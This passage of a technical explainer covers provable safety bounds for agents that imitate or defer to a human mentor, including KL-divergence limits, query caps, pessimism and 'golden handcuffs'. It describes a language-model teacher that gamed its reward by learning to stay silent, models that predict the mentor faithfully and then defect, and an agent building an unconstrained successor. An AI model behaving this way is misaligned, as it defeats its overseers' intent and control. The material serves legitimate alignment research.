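Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a general version of this by the same two steps.

Suppose K is 5 and the mentor causes the event one time in a billion. Then ln(1/p) is 20.7, and the bound is 5.69/20.7, or about 0.27. A divergence of five nats can therefore raise the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to about one in four. A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, because a policy that causes the event with probability 0.269 and otherwise behaves like the mentor has a divergence of about 5 nats. Raising an event's probability to P adds roughly P × ln(1/p) nats of divergence, and the logarithm grows very slowly as p shrinks. To bring the bound below 1% with K = 5, p would have to be below 10⁻²⁴⁷.

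When K is small, most of the bound comes from the ln 2 term, and it's better to solve the first inequality numerically. For K = 0.01 and the same p, the simple formula gives 0.034, while the exact solution is 0.0008, which is still 800,000 times the mentor's probability.

For the travel agency, K could be as high as the number of queries per run, about 487. At that value, the bound is below 1 only for events with p below about 10⁻²¹².

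### When the bad runs are the ones with many queries

The agent can rarely query the mentor and still make a disaster much more likely. In a small example, a plant has two pumps, and each night the mentor picks one at random. Pump A burns out if it runs on all of the first thirty nights. Under the mentor, this has probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. The agent starts with two equally weighted models, the true one and a rival in which the mentor always picks A. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, the true model stays in the top set for all thirty nights.

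While both models remain, the lowest probability is 1/2 for A and zero for B. The agent runs A itself half the time and asks the mentor the other half, so A runs with probability 3/4. The rival drops out as soon as the mentor answers B, which has a 1/4 chance of happening each night. By then the agent has asked twice on average. But A runs thirty times in a row with probability 0.75³⁰, about 1 in 5,600, so the burnout is about 190,000 times as likely as under the mentor.

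In the runs that end in a burnout, θ was 1/2 every night and added up to 15, but its average total over all runs is 2. The runs in which the mentor soon picked B lower the average, and those are exactly the runs in which nothing bad could happen.

### Theorem 5

Cohen and colleagues address this in their Theorem 5, Preserving Unlikeliness, which bounds the probability that the event happens and the true policy is in the top set throughout. The theorem requires the environment and the mentor to be fair. In the proof that follows, P now stands for that joint probability and L for s^(1/3) t^(2/3), the earlier bound on expected queries.

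1. While the true policy is in the top set, the agent is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the mentor to take any given action. Over a whole run these factors multiply to at most e^X, where X is the sum of θ on that run.
2. Theorem 1 limits the sum of θ³ to s, but only on average over all runs. If the event has probability P, the runs in which it happens might account for all of s, so the average within those runs could be as high as s/P.
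3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of X within those runs is then at most L/P^(1/3).
4. Combining these gives P ≤ p × exp( L / P^(1/3) ).

P appears on both sides, and a smaller P makes the exponent larger, because a rarer event could be one with even more querying. Solving for P exactly requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·eˣ. Cohen and colleagues replace it with a slightly looser logarithmic formula:

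P ≤ L³ / ( ln( L³/(27p) ) − 3 ln ln( 1 + L/(3p^(1/3)) ) )³

L³ is t²s, so for a given event the bound gets worse with the square of the length of the run. (The paper's proof outline gives the growth of the expected sum of θ as t², but the proof itself has t^(2/3), which becomes t² when cubed.) The theorem doesn't condition the mentor's run on the top set, so the gap in the proof of Theorem 4 doesn't affect it.

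For very rare events, ln(1/p) dominates the denominator, and the bound is close to

( L / ln(1/p) )³

This is the cube of what the simple bound gives when K = L, ignoring the ln 2. When L is large, the two compare like this:

| ln(1/p) | Simple bound with K = L | Theorem 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × L | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10 × L | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 × L | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The improvement comes from the cubes in Theorem 1. If θ is ten times larger throughout the bad runs, the sum of θ³ in those runs is a thousand times larger. If step 2 used the expected number of queries K instead, it would give P ≤ p × exp(K/P), which is essentially the simple bound.

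The comparison changes if the designer has a good estimate of the actual K, which may be far below L. Theorem 5 then gives the smaller number only when ln(1/p) exceeds about t × √(s/K), which is 2 × 10²⁸ in the travel agency. For the theorem to give any limit below 1 there, ln(1/p) has to exceed L, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹, so p written as a decimal would have to start with some 27 billion billion zeros.

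Theorem 5 gives no limit for the one-in-a-billion event even with better settings. With at least two actions and α/w no higher than 10%, s is at least 72,000. L is therefore at least 41.6 even for a single step, which exceeds the ln(1/p) of 20.7.

A cruder bound is often better. Since θ never exceeds 1, step 1 alone gives P ≤ 2ᵗ × p. Theorem 5's bound is always larger than p × e^L, and e^L exceeds 2ᵗ until the run is about 3s steps long, so until then the crude bound is smaller for every event. In the two-action problem with s = 4.8 × 10¹², reaching that length takes about 460,000 years at one decision a second. In longer runs, Theorem 5 gives the better bound only when ln(1/p) is roughly between L and 0.69 × t. The crude bound requires only the minimum rule and that the true policy stays in the top set, so it holds even if the agent learns nothing. But it is too large to be useful for most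 events, since after a hundred steps it already multiplies p by 10³⁰.

### Capping the sum of θ

Now suppose the sum of θ can't exceed some number Q on any run. Step 1 then gives

P ≤ e^Q × p

for every event, as long as the true policy stays in the top set. With Q = 5, a one-in-a-billion event has a probability of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. When 5 was only the average, the limit was 0.27.

The agent can enforce such a cap because it computes θ before anyone acts. It keeps a running total of θ, and if the next value would take the total past Q, it hands that step to the mentor. When the mentor is certain to act, the step adds nothing to the ratio, so it doesn't count towards the total. The proof that the true policy probably stays in the top set still holds, because the decision to hand over doesn't depend on what the mentor is about to do.

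With Q = 5, the agent at the pumps uses up its allowance in ten nights. If the rival model is still in the top set at that point, the mentor picks the pump every night until she picks B. The chance of a burnout falls from 1 in 5,600 to 0.75¹⁰ × 0.5²⁰, or about 5 in 100 million.

The same multiplication appears in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), which shows that if a policy is never more than e^G times as likely as a reference policy to take an action, it is never more than e^(HG) times as likely to produce any given sequence of H steps. A limit on the running total is more flexible than a fixed limit per step, because the agent can use its allowance on a few uncertain decisions or spread it over many nearly settled ones.

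A designer who knows the safe policy's probabilities can cap the ratio directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps each action's probability at a fixed multiple of the safe policy's and rescales the rest. It chooses the multiple using calibration data and reverts to the safe policy if no multiple meets the risk target. The imitator doesn't have access to the mentor's probabilities, so it has to rely on θ instead.

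Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a similar guarantee for a single output. Their method combines several generative models, of which an unknown subset is safe. It draws a candidate from a random model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the candidate is under the models that assign it the lowest probabilities. After R rejections it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. They consider this multiplied risk tolerable because a safe model should be extremely unlikely to produce an unsafe output.

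When R = 1 and the comparison is with only the single safest model, their method gives each output the lowest probability any model gives it, and declines with the remaining probability. This is Cohen and colleagues' rule with a refusal in place of a query. The refusal method defines a refusal as safe, so refusing doesn't increase the risk. The imitator has an extra factor of 1 + θ because a query also leads to an action, which may contribute to the disaster. But the refusal method's guarantee applies to one prompt at a time and excludes harm that builds up over several interactions, while the cap on θ covers the entire run.

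### What a cap costs

In the pump example, the cap makes the mentor's answers come sooner but doesn't change how many she gives on average. She has to pick B once before the rival drops out, and that takes two answers on average whether the agent asks half the time or every time.

The travel agency should be similar. The agent there could even have a cap of zero, so that it acts only when all the models in the top set agree exactly. Each client would still need roughly 140 answers to settle the slowest question, so the total should stay near 487. By step 1,000 of the run described earlier, the mentor would have handled all sixty or so of client 2's requests instead of 44.

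A cap adds a lot of work for the mentor when the models differ slightly for a long time. Suppose the two remaining models give "yes" probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501. Then θ is 0.001, and an uncapped agent asks about 1,000 times in a million steps. With Q = 5, the allowance runs out after 5,000 steps. Each answer provides only about two millionths of a nat of evidence, so shifting the odds between the models by a factor of a million takes about 7 million answers. The mentor would therefore have to make almost all of the remaining 995,000 decisions herself. If 0.500 is the true probability, she would be preventing a divergence of only about half a nat over the million steps.

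Such cases are hard to avoid if the cap has to be tight. In a 2021 online discussion of the imitation paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within 1 + ε times the mentor's, and guessed at least on the order of 1/ε. The cap gives this guarantee when Q is about ε, and a simple case supports his guess. If the mentor takes some action with probability ε and a rival model gives that action probability zero, θ is ε, so a single step uses up the allowance. The mentor then has to act for about 1/ε steps before she takes the action and rules out the rival. Limiting the increase to 1% therefore takes about a hundred steps for this one rival.

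The worst-case result of Plaut and colleagues implies that no scheme can keep the mentor's workload from queries small in every problem. A cap at least lets the mentor see how much of her time the agent is taking up.

### Events the mentor never causes

If p is exactly zero, all these bounds give zero, even without a cap and however many queries the agent makes.

A bound on a different measure of distance might not give zero. In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues consider limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. A limit of 0.01 would let the agent cause an event up to 1% of the time even if that event were impossible under the other policy.

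But p = 0 is a strict condition. A person who would never deliberately send a client's details to the wrong address might still do so by accident. If the probability of that is one in a billion, a divergence of 5 nats again allows the agent to do it with probability 0.27. Nor does the mentor's never having caused the event so far establish that p = 0, since an agent that has only watched her can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The next section covers guarantees for such unprecedented events.

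For the real agent, which keeps acting even if the true policy leaves the top set, every bound on P needs α/w added to it:

| Condition | Limit for p = 10⁻⁹ | Limit for p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of at most 5 nats | 0.27 + α/w | α/w |
| Theorem 5, with α/w at most 10% | none | α/w |
| Sum of θ at most 5 on every run | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ + α/w | α/w |

When α/w is 1%, the cap's limit on the probability of the one-in-a-billion event is also about 1%, because α/w makes up nearly all of it. To benefit from the cap's precision, the designer needs an α/w of around 10⁻⁷ or less. That makes α 100,000 times smaller and the worst-case bound on querying 10¹⁵ times larger, although it would add only about 150 queries in the travel agency. Adding α/w in full is pessimistic, because it counts every run in which the true policy drops out as a disaster.

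### Harms with no upper limit

Earlier formal work on imitation assumes a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption overlooks how bad rare events can be. People carry on after one-in-ten misfortunes. One-in-a-hundred events can be worse, and in a world that humans largely control, most devastating events have a chance below 1%. There is no obvious limit on how bad a one-in-a-billion event might be, and if a mentor never does something, she may have an arbitrarily good reason. An increase in an event's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1% should therefore worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%. They present Theorem 5 as relevant even when harm has no upper limit.

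KL divergence does treat the two increases differently. Going from 1% to 2% requires a divergence of at least 0.004 nats, and going from 10⁻⁹ to 1% requires at least 0.15. The second divergence is only about 39 times as large, although the second increase multiplies the probability by ten million. An agent whose whole-history divergence could be as large as 0.15 nats might therefore raise a probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, the change that Cohen and colleagues say matters most. Theorem 5 can't rule out this increase either, because it gives no limit for an event this likely.

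Expected harm stays limited only if the bound on P shrinks at least as fast as the harm grows. Under the simple bound, harm can grow only in proportion to ln(1/p), so a one-in-a-billion event could be at most nine times as bad as a one-in-ten event. Under the cube in Theorem 5, it could be at most 729 times as bad, once events are rare enough for the theorem to apply. Real disasters can easily exceed both figures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a related problem with language models trained for reward, where a KL penalty fails to protect against errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are not rare enough.

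The cap suits the argument much better. It limits the increase in any history's probability to a factor of e^Q, so expected harm also grows by at most that factor, however large the harm. With Q = 5, the factor is about 148. This again holds only while the true policy is in the top set. In the remaining runs, which have probability up to α/w, the agent may do things the mentor would never do. If harm has no upper limit, no positive α/w is small enough to guarantee that expected harm stays finite.

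## Giving the agent a goal of its own while keeping it near the mentor

At best, a pure imitator does as well as its mentor. To do better, a designer can give the agent a reward to maximise and let it depart from the mentor when that would increase the reward. The agent then has to learn which actions bring reward, and it has an incentive to diverge, so the earlier bounds no longer apply as they stand. One way to keep control is to give the agent a divergence budget, measured in nats. Another is to let the agent diverge and rule out only events that nobody has caused before.

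### What full exploration leads to

In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues study agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment, such an agent's expected reward from its current position eventually approaches the best that any policy could get from there. This is a weak demand, because even an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy could do better from there.

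Even so, the demand is dangerous. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. It then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent presses some button ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh press and pays maximal reward forever after it.
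2. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it acts the same in both. In the second one it passes up a better option forever, which means it isn't asymptotically optimal.
3. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying every course of action, without end, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up.
4. If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving a thousand tries is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it falls towards zero after that.

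The agent avoids destruction only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose those opportunities only by losing most of its power to act.

Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It has models of the environment and the mentor, and it usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over its models. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn by watching her, measured as the KL divergence from its later beliefs to its present ones. It starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

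Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Only Mentee's exploration is safe, however. When it chooses its own actions, it relies on its averaged beliefs, and if these generalise badly it could do something fatal that the mentor would have avoided. The paper gives no guarantee against this.

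### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the reward-seeking part of the agent cautious too. Their agent collects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy. This worst-case expected reward is the agent's *pessimistic value*. Raising β brings in more models and makes the agent more cautious.

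To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the models and that real rewards never drop below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't give a rate of convergence for either result.

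Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has not happened yet, such as the deletion of every client's records. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor does, or nobody does. Here w is the prior weight on the true model of the world, and c is the relative weight of a *twin* of that model. The twin matches the true world until E happens and then pays zero reward forever.

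Until E happens, the twin and the truth predict everything equally well, so evidence can't separate them and the twin's weight stays at c times the truth's. By the martingale argument used for the imitator, the truth's weight probably never falls very far, so with β close enough to 1 the agent always includes the twin among the worlds it plans for. Causing E is worth nothing in the twin, so the agent does something else, or defers if it can't find a policy with a positive pessimistic value. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%.

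E only has to be recognisable with little enough computation that the twin belongs to the agent's class of models. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance. If a computation within that limit can tell which actions the mentor would never take, then E can be the event that the agent takes one of them. Like the imitator, a sufficiently pessimistic agent then probably never takes those actions.

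The agent doesn't stay near the mentor in KL divergence. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether it would become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1, and they found a simple counterexample. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. If an agent always chose heads, its KL divergence from the mentor would grow by 0.69 nats per step, or 693 nats in a thousand steps.

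Now suppose an observer tests whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure of a bias. With the agent running, the observer will eventually become that sure. This looks like an unprecedented event that the agent should avoid, and counting heads is simple enough for the safety theorem to apply. Both results can hold only if, for β close to 1, the mentor probably makes the flip that takes the observer past 99%. The agent brings the count close to the threshold, and an ordinary choice by the mentor then crosses it. So the theorem makes the agent unlikely to take the last step towards such an event, but doesn't limit how likely the event is.

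In this example the divergence is welcome because heads gives more reward. A guarantee about unprecedented events lets the agent improve on the mentor in familiar situations, where a tight KL limit would hold it back. But it doesn't protect against the agent often doing what the mentor rarely does.

### A divergence budget measured from the wrong policy

Developers of language models usually penalise or limit the KL divergence from a base policy instead. If the base policy were the mentor's policy, the previous section's conversion from nats to probabilities would apply directly, with the KL limit as the divergence over the whole history.

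A reward-seeking agent is more dangerous than an imitator with the same divergence from the mentor, because it diverges in whatever way raises its reward most, even if the mentor would almost never act that way.

Other measures of the agent's distance from the base policy do worse. In their paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions the agent takes more often than the base policy does are those that maximise reward, even if the base policy copies the mentor perfectly. These actions worry them because, if the reward differs even slightly from what the designers want, near-maximal reward can be a sign that something has gone wrong.

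In practice the designer doesn't know the mentor's probabilities and has to use a learned imitator as the base policy. Suppose something unfamiliar happens, and the imitator assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance to the mentor sending only blank messages from then on. She would never do this, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out. An agent that sends only blank messages from then on has a divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, over its whole remaining lifetime, but its divergence from the mentor is infinite.

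The divergence doesn't keep growing because the imitator treats every action in the history as evidence about the mentor, including the agent's own. After a few blanks, it assigns further blanks a higher probability, so later ones add almost nothing to the divergence. An imitator that learned only from the mentor's choices would assign each new blank the same small probability, and each would add 6.9 nats. Language models resemble the first imitator because they condition on all the text so far.

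Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal Bayesian imitator. Its models are all computable policies, weighted by program length with the 2⁻ᴸ prior. The mentor has chosen the actions so far, and an event E now happens for the first time. For any expected reward v below the maximum, there is then a policy that earns more than v and satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

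K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, and ξ is the probability that the agent's own Bayesian mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search and for Bayes' rule. (The formula as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit if the logarithm is natural.) The proof has four steps:

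1. Take any model of the mentor and modify it, so that it follows the original until E happens and then switches to a policy that earns more than v.
2. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions. No amount of data from the mentor can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the modified models together hold at least 2^−Δ of the posterior. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under the high-reward policy, so the log ratio never exceeds Δ × ln 2.

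Evidence from before E happens can't rule out the modified models, just as it can't rule out the twin worlds in the pessimism paper. A pessimistic planner responds by avoiding E, but an agent with a KL budget can use E as an opportunity to change its behavior.

The bound doesn't depend on how long the mentor has been providing data. The only effect of more data is that more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one tends to take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing to happen to someone last month with the simplest in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because reaching step T is itself an unprecedented event and some enormous values of T have very short descriptions. An agent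 that can wait can imitate the base policy until such a step arrives, without adding any divergence.

How worrying this is depends on Δ, which the paper doesn't calculate. A budget of 10 nats is only about 14 bits, and a program that searches for high-reward policies is surely longer than that. So the theorem doesn't show that a tight budget for the agent's whole life would fail. But a small limit per step can add up to a large total. At 0.001 nats per step, an agent accumulates 1,000 nats in a million steps, enough for a program of about 1,440 bits.

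### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In an experiment in the same paper, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, to play a student in a written conversation. The agent played the teacher, with Mixtral as both its starting point and its base policy. After each reply from the student, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received the score as a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

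The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the agent so that it couldn't exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of those four because it got much less reward than the others.

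The agents learned to stay silent. If the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and the scoring model gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish this pattern, after which each further silence used very little of the budget. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and more reward. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small to make the silence reliable, but it used almost all of it on this and had moderate success.

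GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by each side.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 5 percentage points either way, so noise in the comparisons does not explain any of these gaps. More optimisation made the teaching worse and simpler.

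Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. The smaller budget per token therefore didn't make the agent look more like the base model. They advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

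The experiment can't measure the agent's divergence from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data, because nobody knows how likely those people were to write any given text, so Cohen and colleagues argue from plausibility. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. That seems right for real conversations, but web text also contains many broken documents, which may be part of the reason a model trained on it assigns as much probability to blank lines as it does.

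The results support part of the theory. A learned imitator can still show simple behaviour that its sources would hardly ever show, and reward-seeking leads to it. Another part of the theory is that reward-maximising policies are simple in general. The experiment doesn't test this, since silence is simple for other reasons. Nothing catastrophic happened, as both the base model and the training were too weak to reproduce the theorem's scenario, in which an agent waits for something new and then pursues reward by any means.

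### Letting the agent decline to act

The minimum rule fixes the problem. While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum i(a) never exceeds the mentor's probability d(a), so for any policy π

π(a) ln( π(a) / i(a) ) ≥ π(a) ln( π(a) / d(a) )

Adding this up over actions and steps shows that the divergence from π to the minima is at least the divergence from π to the mentor. A policy that keeps its divergence from the minima within a budget of b nats therefore stays within b nats of the mentor. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

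In the earlier Michelin example, the minima were 1/3 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the mentor's true probability of "yes" is 2/3, an agent that always answers "yes" has a divergence of 0.41 nats from her and 1.10 nats from the minima. Measuring from the minima therefore uses up the budget faster than necessary, which errs on the side of safety. Because the minimum for "no" is 0, an agent that ever answers "no" by itself exceeds any budget.

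The minima sum to 1 − θ, so an agent that always acts diverges from them by at least ln(1/(1 − θ)) at every step, even if it doesn't pursue reward. With θ = 0.01, a budget of 10 nats would run out within about a thousand steps. If every action has a minimum of zero, no budget is large enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose. The base policy gives declining a probability of θ, so an agent that declines that often and otherwise follows the minima uses none of its budget.

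The designer can decide what declining leads to. Giving every interrupted run a reward of zero encourages the agent to act whenever its budget allows. Cohen and colleagues would prefer the mentor to take over if she is available. Her actions then become part of the history, and the derivation in the section on whole histories extends to this case, although the paper doesn't take this step. If the agent asks at least as often as the pure imitator would, and the true policy stays in the top set,

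whole-history divergence from the mentor ≤ b + expected sum of θ

The second term is the pure imitator's bound, so pursuing reward adds at most the budget to it. The limit on the sum of θ³ still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on what the agent does when it acts alone. But the actual sum may well be larger than an imitator's, since an agent pursuing reward has more reason to go where its models disagree.

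Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent kept this close to the mentor can't become arbitrarily better than her. They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic. They haven't tested this version in experiments because nobody yet knows how to approximate the minimum rule in a large model.

### An imagined loss that makes novelty unattractive

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen return to guarantees about unprecedented events and use a simpler agent than the 2020 pessimist. It maximises expected reward, averaged over its models of the world, rather than planning for the worst case. The agent is cautious because its models allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new can therefore gain it little but could lose it a great deal.

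One or more mentors can take over in two ways:

- **Safety trigger.** If the agent's expected future reward (a discounted average) falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **Random trigger.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a period that grows with the logarithm of t. These periods show the agent what the mentors can achieve.

On average, the safety trigger operates at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) times, where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight on the true world. The random trigger becomes rarer but never stops. With γ = 0.99, each period lasts about 230 steps by step one million, when mentors are in control about 70% of the time according to the formula. Their share is still about 26% at step one billion and about 4% at step one trillion.

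Ebtekar and Cohen bound the agent's regret relative to its best mentor. They prove that, for any positive ε, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best mentor's by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The comparison starts from wherever the agent is at each step, so, as with asymptotic optimality, it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost. The 2020 paper had only one mentor and gave no rate.

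The safety result says that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E from the history and the latest action, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E.

The agent's prior covers all computable worlds, including some that behave normally until E happens and give a reward of −L forever afterwards. Past experience can't rule these out. Suppose their total posterior probability is one millionth when E happens, and L is 2 million. The expected reward after E is then at most 1 − 2,000,001/1,000,000, which is just below −1. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has an expected reward above −1, so it never picks an action that triggers E. If a mentor triggers E, the expected reward falls in the same way and she keeps control for at least the next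 step.

Unlike the other guarantees, this one has no failure probability. It depends on what the prior contains, not on whether the true model keeps enough weight. The protection can also continue after a mentor first causes the event. If L is a thousand times the required minimum, mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent can cause it.

These theorems don't bound KL divergence. In the coin-flip example, they would allow the agent to choose heads nearly every time once that had become familiar. A rare accident of the mentor's can also become common if it has happened often enough to no longer count as novel. The theorems limit which events the agent can be the first to cause, but not how else its behaviour can differ from the mentor's.

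Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, so the protection covers only simple events. If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event, and the agent avoids all such actions. A human mentor has no short description, and an event that takes 1,000 bits to specify needs an L of more than 10³⁰¹. A large L also weakens the regret bound, which contains the term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). Even if K(E) + C were only 20 bits, L would be about a million, and the bound would be vacuous for the first 3 × 10³⁸ steps or so.

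Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. The agent isn't computable, since its prior ranges over all programs, and they have no experiments to show whether an approximation could be both safe and useful. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids being the first to achieve something valuable that no mentor could. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to show that they were safe. The agent might also build a successor that doesn't have the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes over the original agent may have no way to stop the new one.

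## Using the method with real learners and real mentors

The travel agency satisfies every assumption in the proofs because its designers wrote both the mentor and the list of models. For a real task, the builder must choose the models, find a way to compute with them, and recruit a person to answer the queries. The assumptions can fail at any of these steps, often without visibly affecting θ.

### No model matches a real person

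Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model of a mentor will always differ from the mentor, so realizability is infeasible in many settings. They conjecture that if the best approximation of the mentor in the model class rarely causes certain bad events, the agent will rarely cause them either. They don't prove this, but a limited version follows from the earlier arguments.

Call the best approximation m, and suppose the mentor is never more than 1 + ε times as likely as m to take any action. The proof that the true policy stays in the top set used z, the inverse of its weight, which can't rise on average. For m, z can rise on average by a factor of up to 1 + ε at each query. The chance that m leaves the top set within n queries is therefore at most

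(α/w) × (1 + ε)ⁿ

where w is now the prior weight on m. While m stays in the top set, the agent is at most 1 + (1 + ε)θ times as likely as m to take any action. If the setting is fair, the KL bounds based on θ then hold with m in the mentor's place and θ multiplied by 1 + ε. Theorem 1 no longer applies, though, so nothing guarantees that θ shrinks.

This guarantee weakens as the agent asks more questions. With ε = 0.01 and α/w at one in a million, the chance of losing m is at most about 1 in 8,000 after 487 queries, the average number in the travel agency. The bound reaches 1 by about 1,400 queries. Making α ten times smaller delays this by roughly 230 queries.

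The condition on m is also easy to violate, because people make slips. If m gives zero probability to a mistyped answer, one typo eliminates m. A common remedy is to spread a little probability, say 1%, over all the actions in every model, but the minimum rule then lets the agent take any action by itself. In the travel agency, it would send a client who insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one about 0.5% of the time, and have an even chance of losing her after about 150 recommendations. It seems better to use the spread-out probabilities only for updating the weights, and the original ones for choosing actions. A typo then does m little harm, and while m is in the top set, the agent still never takes an action by itself that m rules out.

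An unusually long period of querying can be a sign that none of the agent's models matches the mentor. Suppose the mentor answers yes half the time and the agent has two models, which put the probability of yes at 0.4 and 0.6. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, if either model were right, the other would leave the top set after about 400 queries. Because both are equally wrong, the odds between them drift randomly, and one drops out only after about 6,400 queries on average. θ then falls to zero and the agent keeps the surviving model permanently, diverging from the mentor by 0.02 nats per answer. If the models had put the probability at 0.6 and 0.9 instead, the agent would have settled on 0.6 quickly, without this warning.

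### Harmful models and a small prior weight

A broader class of models is more likely to contain a good approximation of the mentor, but it makes w smaller and lets in unwanted models. The discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is mostly about models that predict the mentor well until some chosen moment and then predict an action that serves another purpose.

In the earlier thousand-model example, each wrong model predicts "no" at a different step. Christiano described a harmful version in which all the harmful models also predict the same catastrophic action at one unknown decision, so the agent again has to ask every time. He thought the prior weight w on the correct model of a person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make 1/w queries hopeless.

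Cohen agreed about the case but thought it was unrealistic for early learning. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. While that continues, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Eventually, the remaining rivals may all be models that could predict correctly but deliberately depart from the truth. The number of queries then depends on how much weight these models have relative to the true one.

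They disagreed about that ratio. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since a hundred bits is a tiny difference between models a trillion bits long. Cohen guessed that the harmful models would be longer than the honest one, because each has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example if it generates a longer program and then runs it. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure the ratio.

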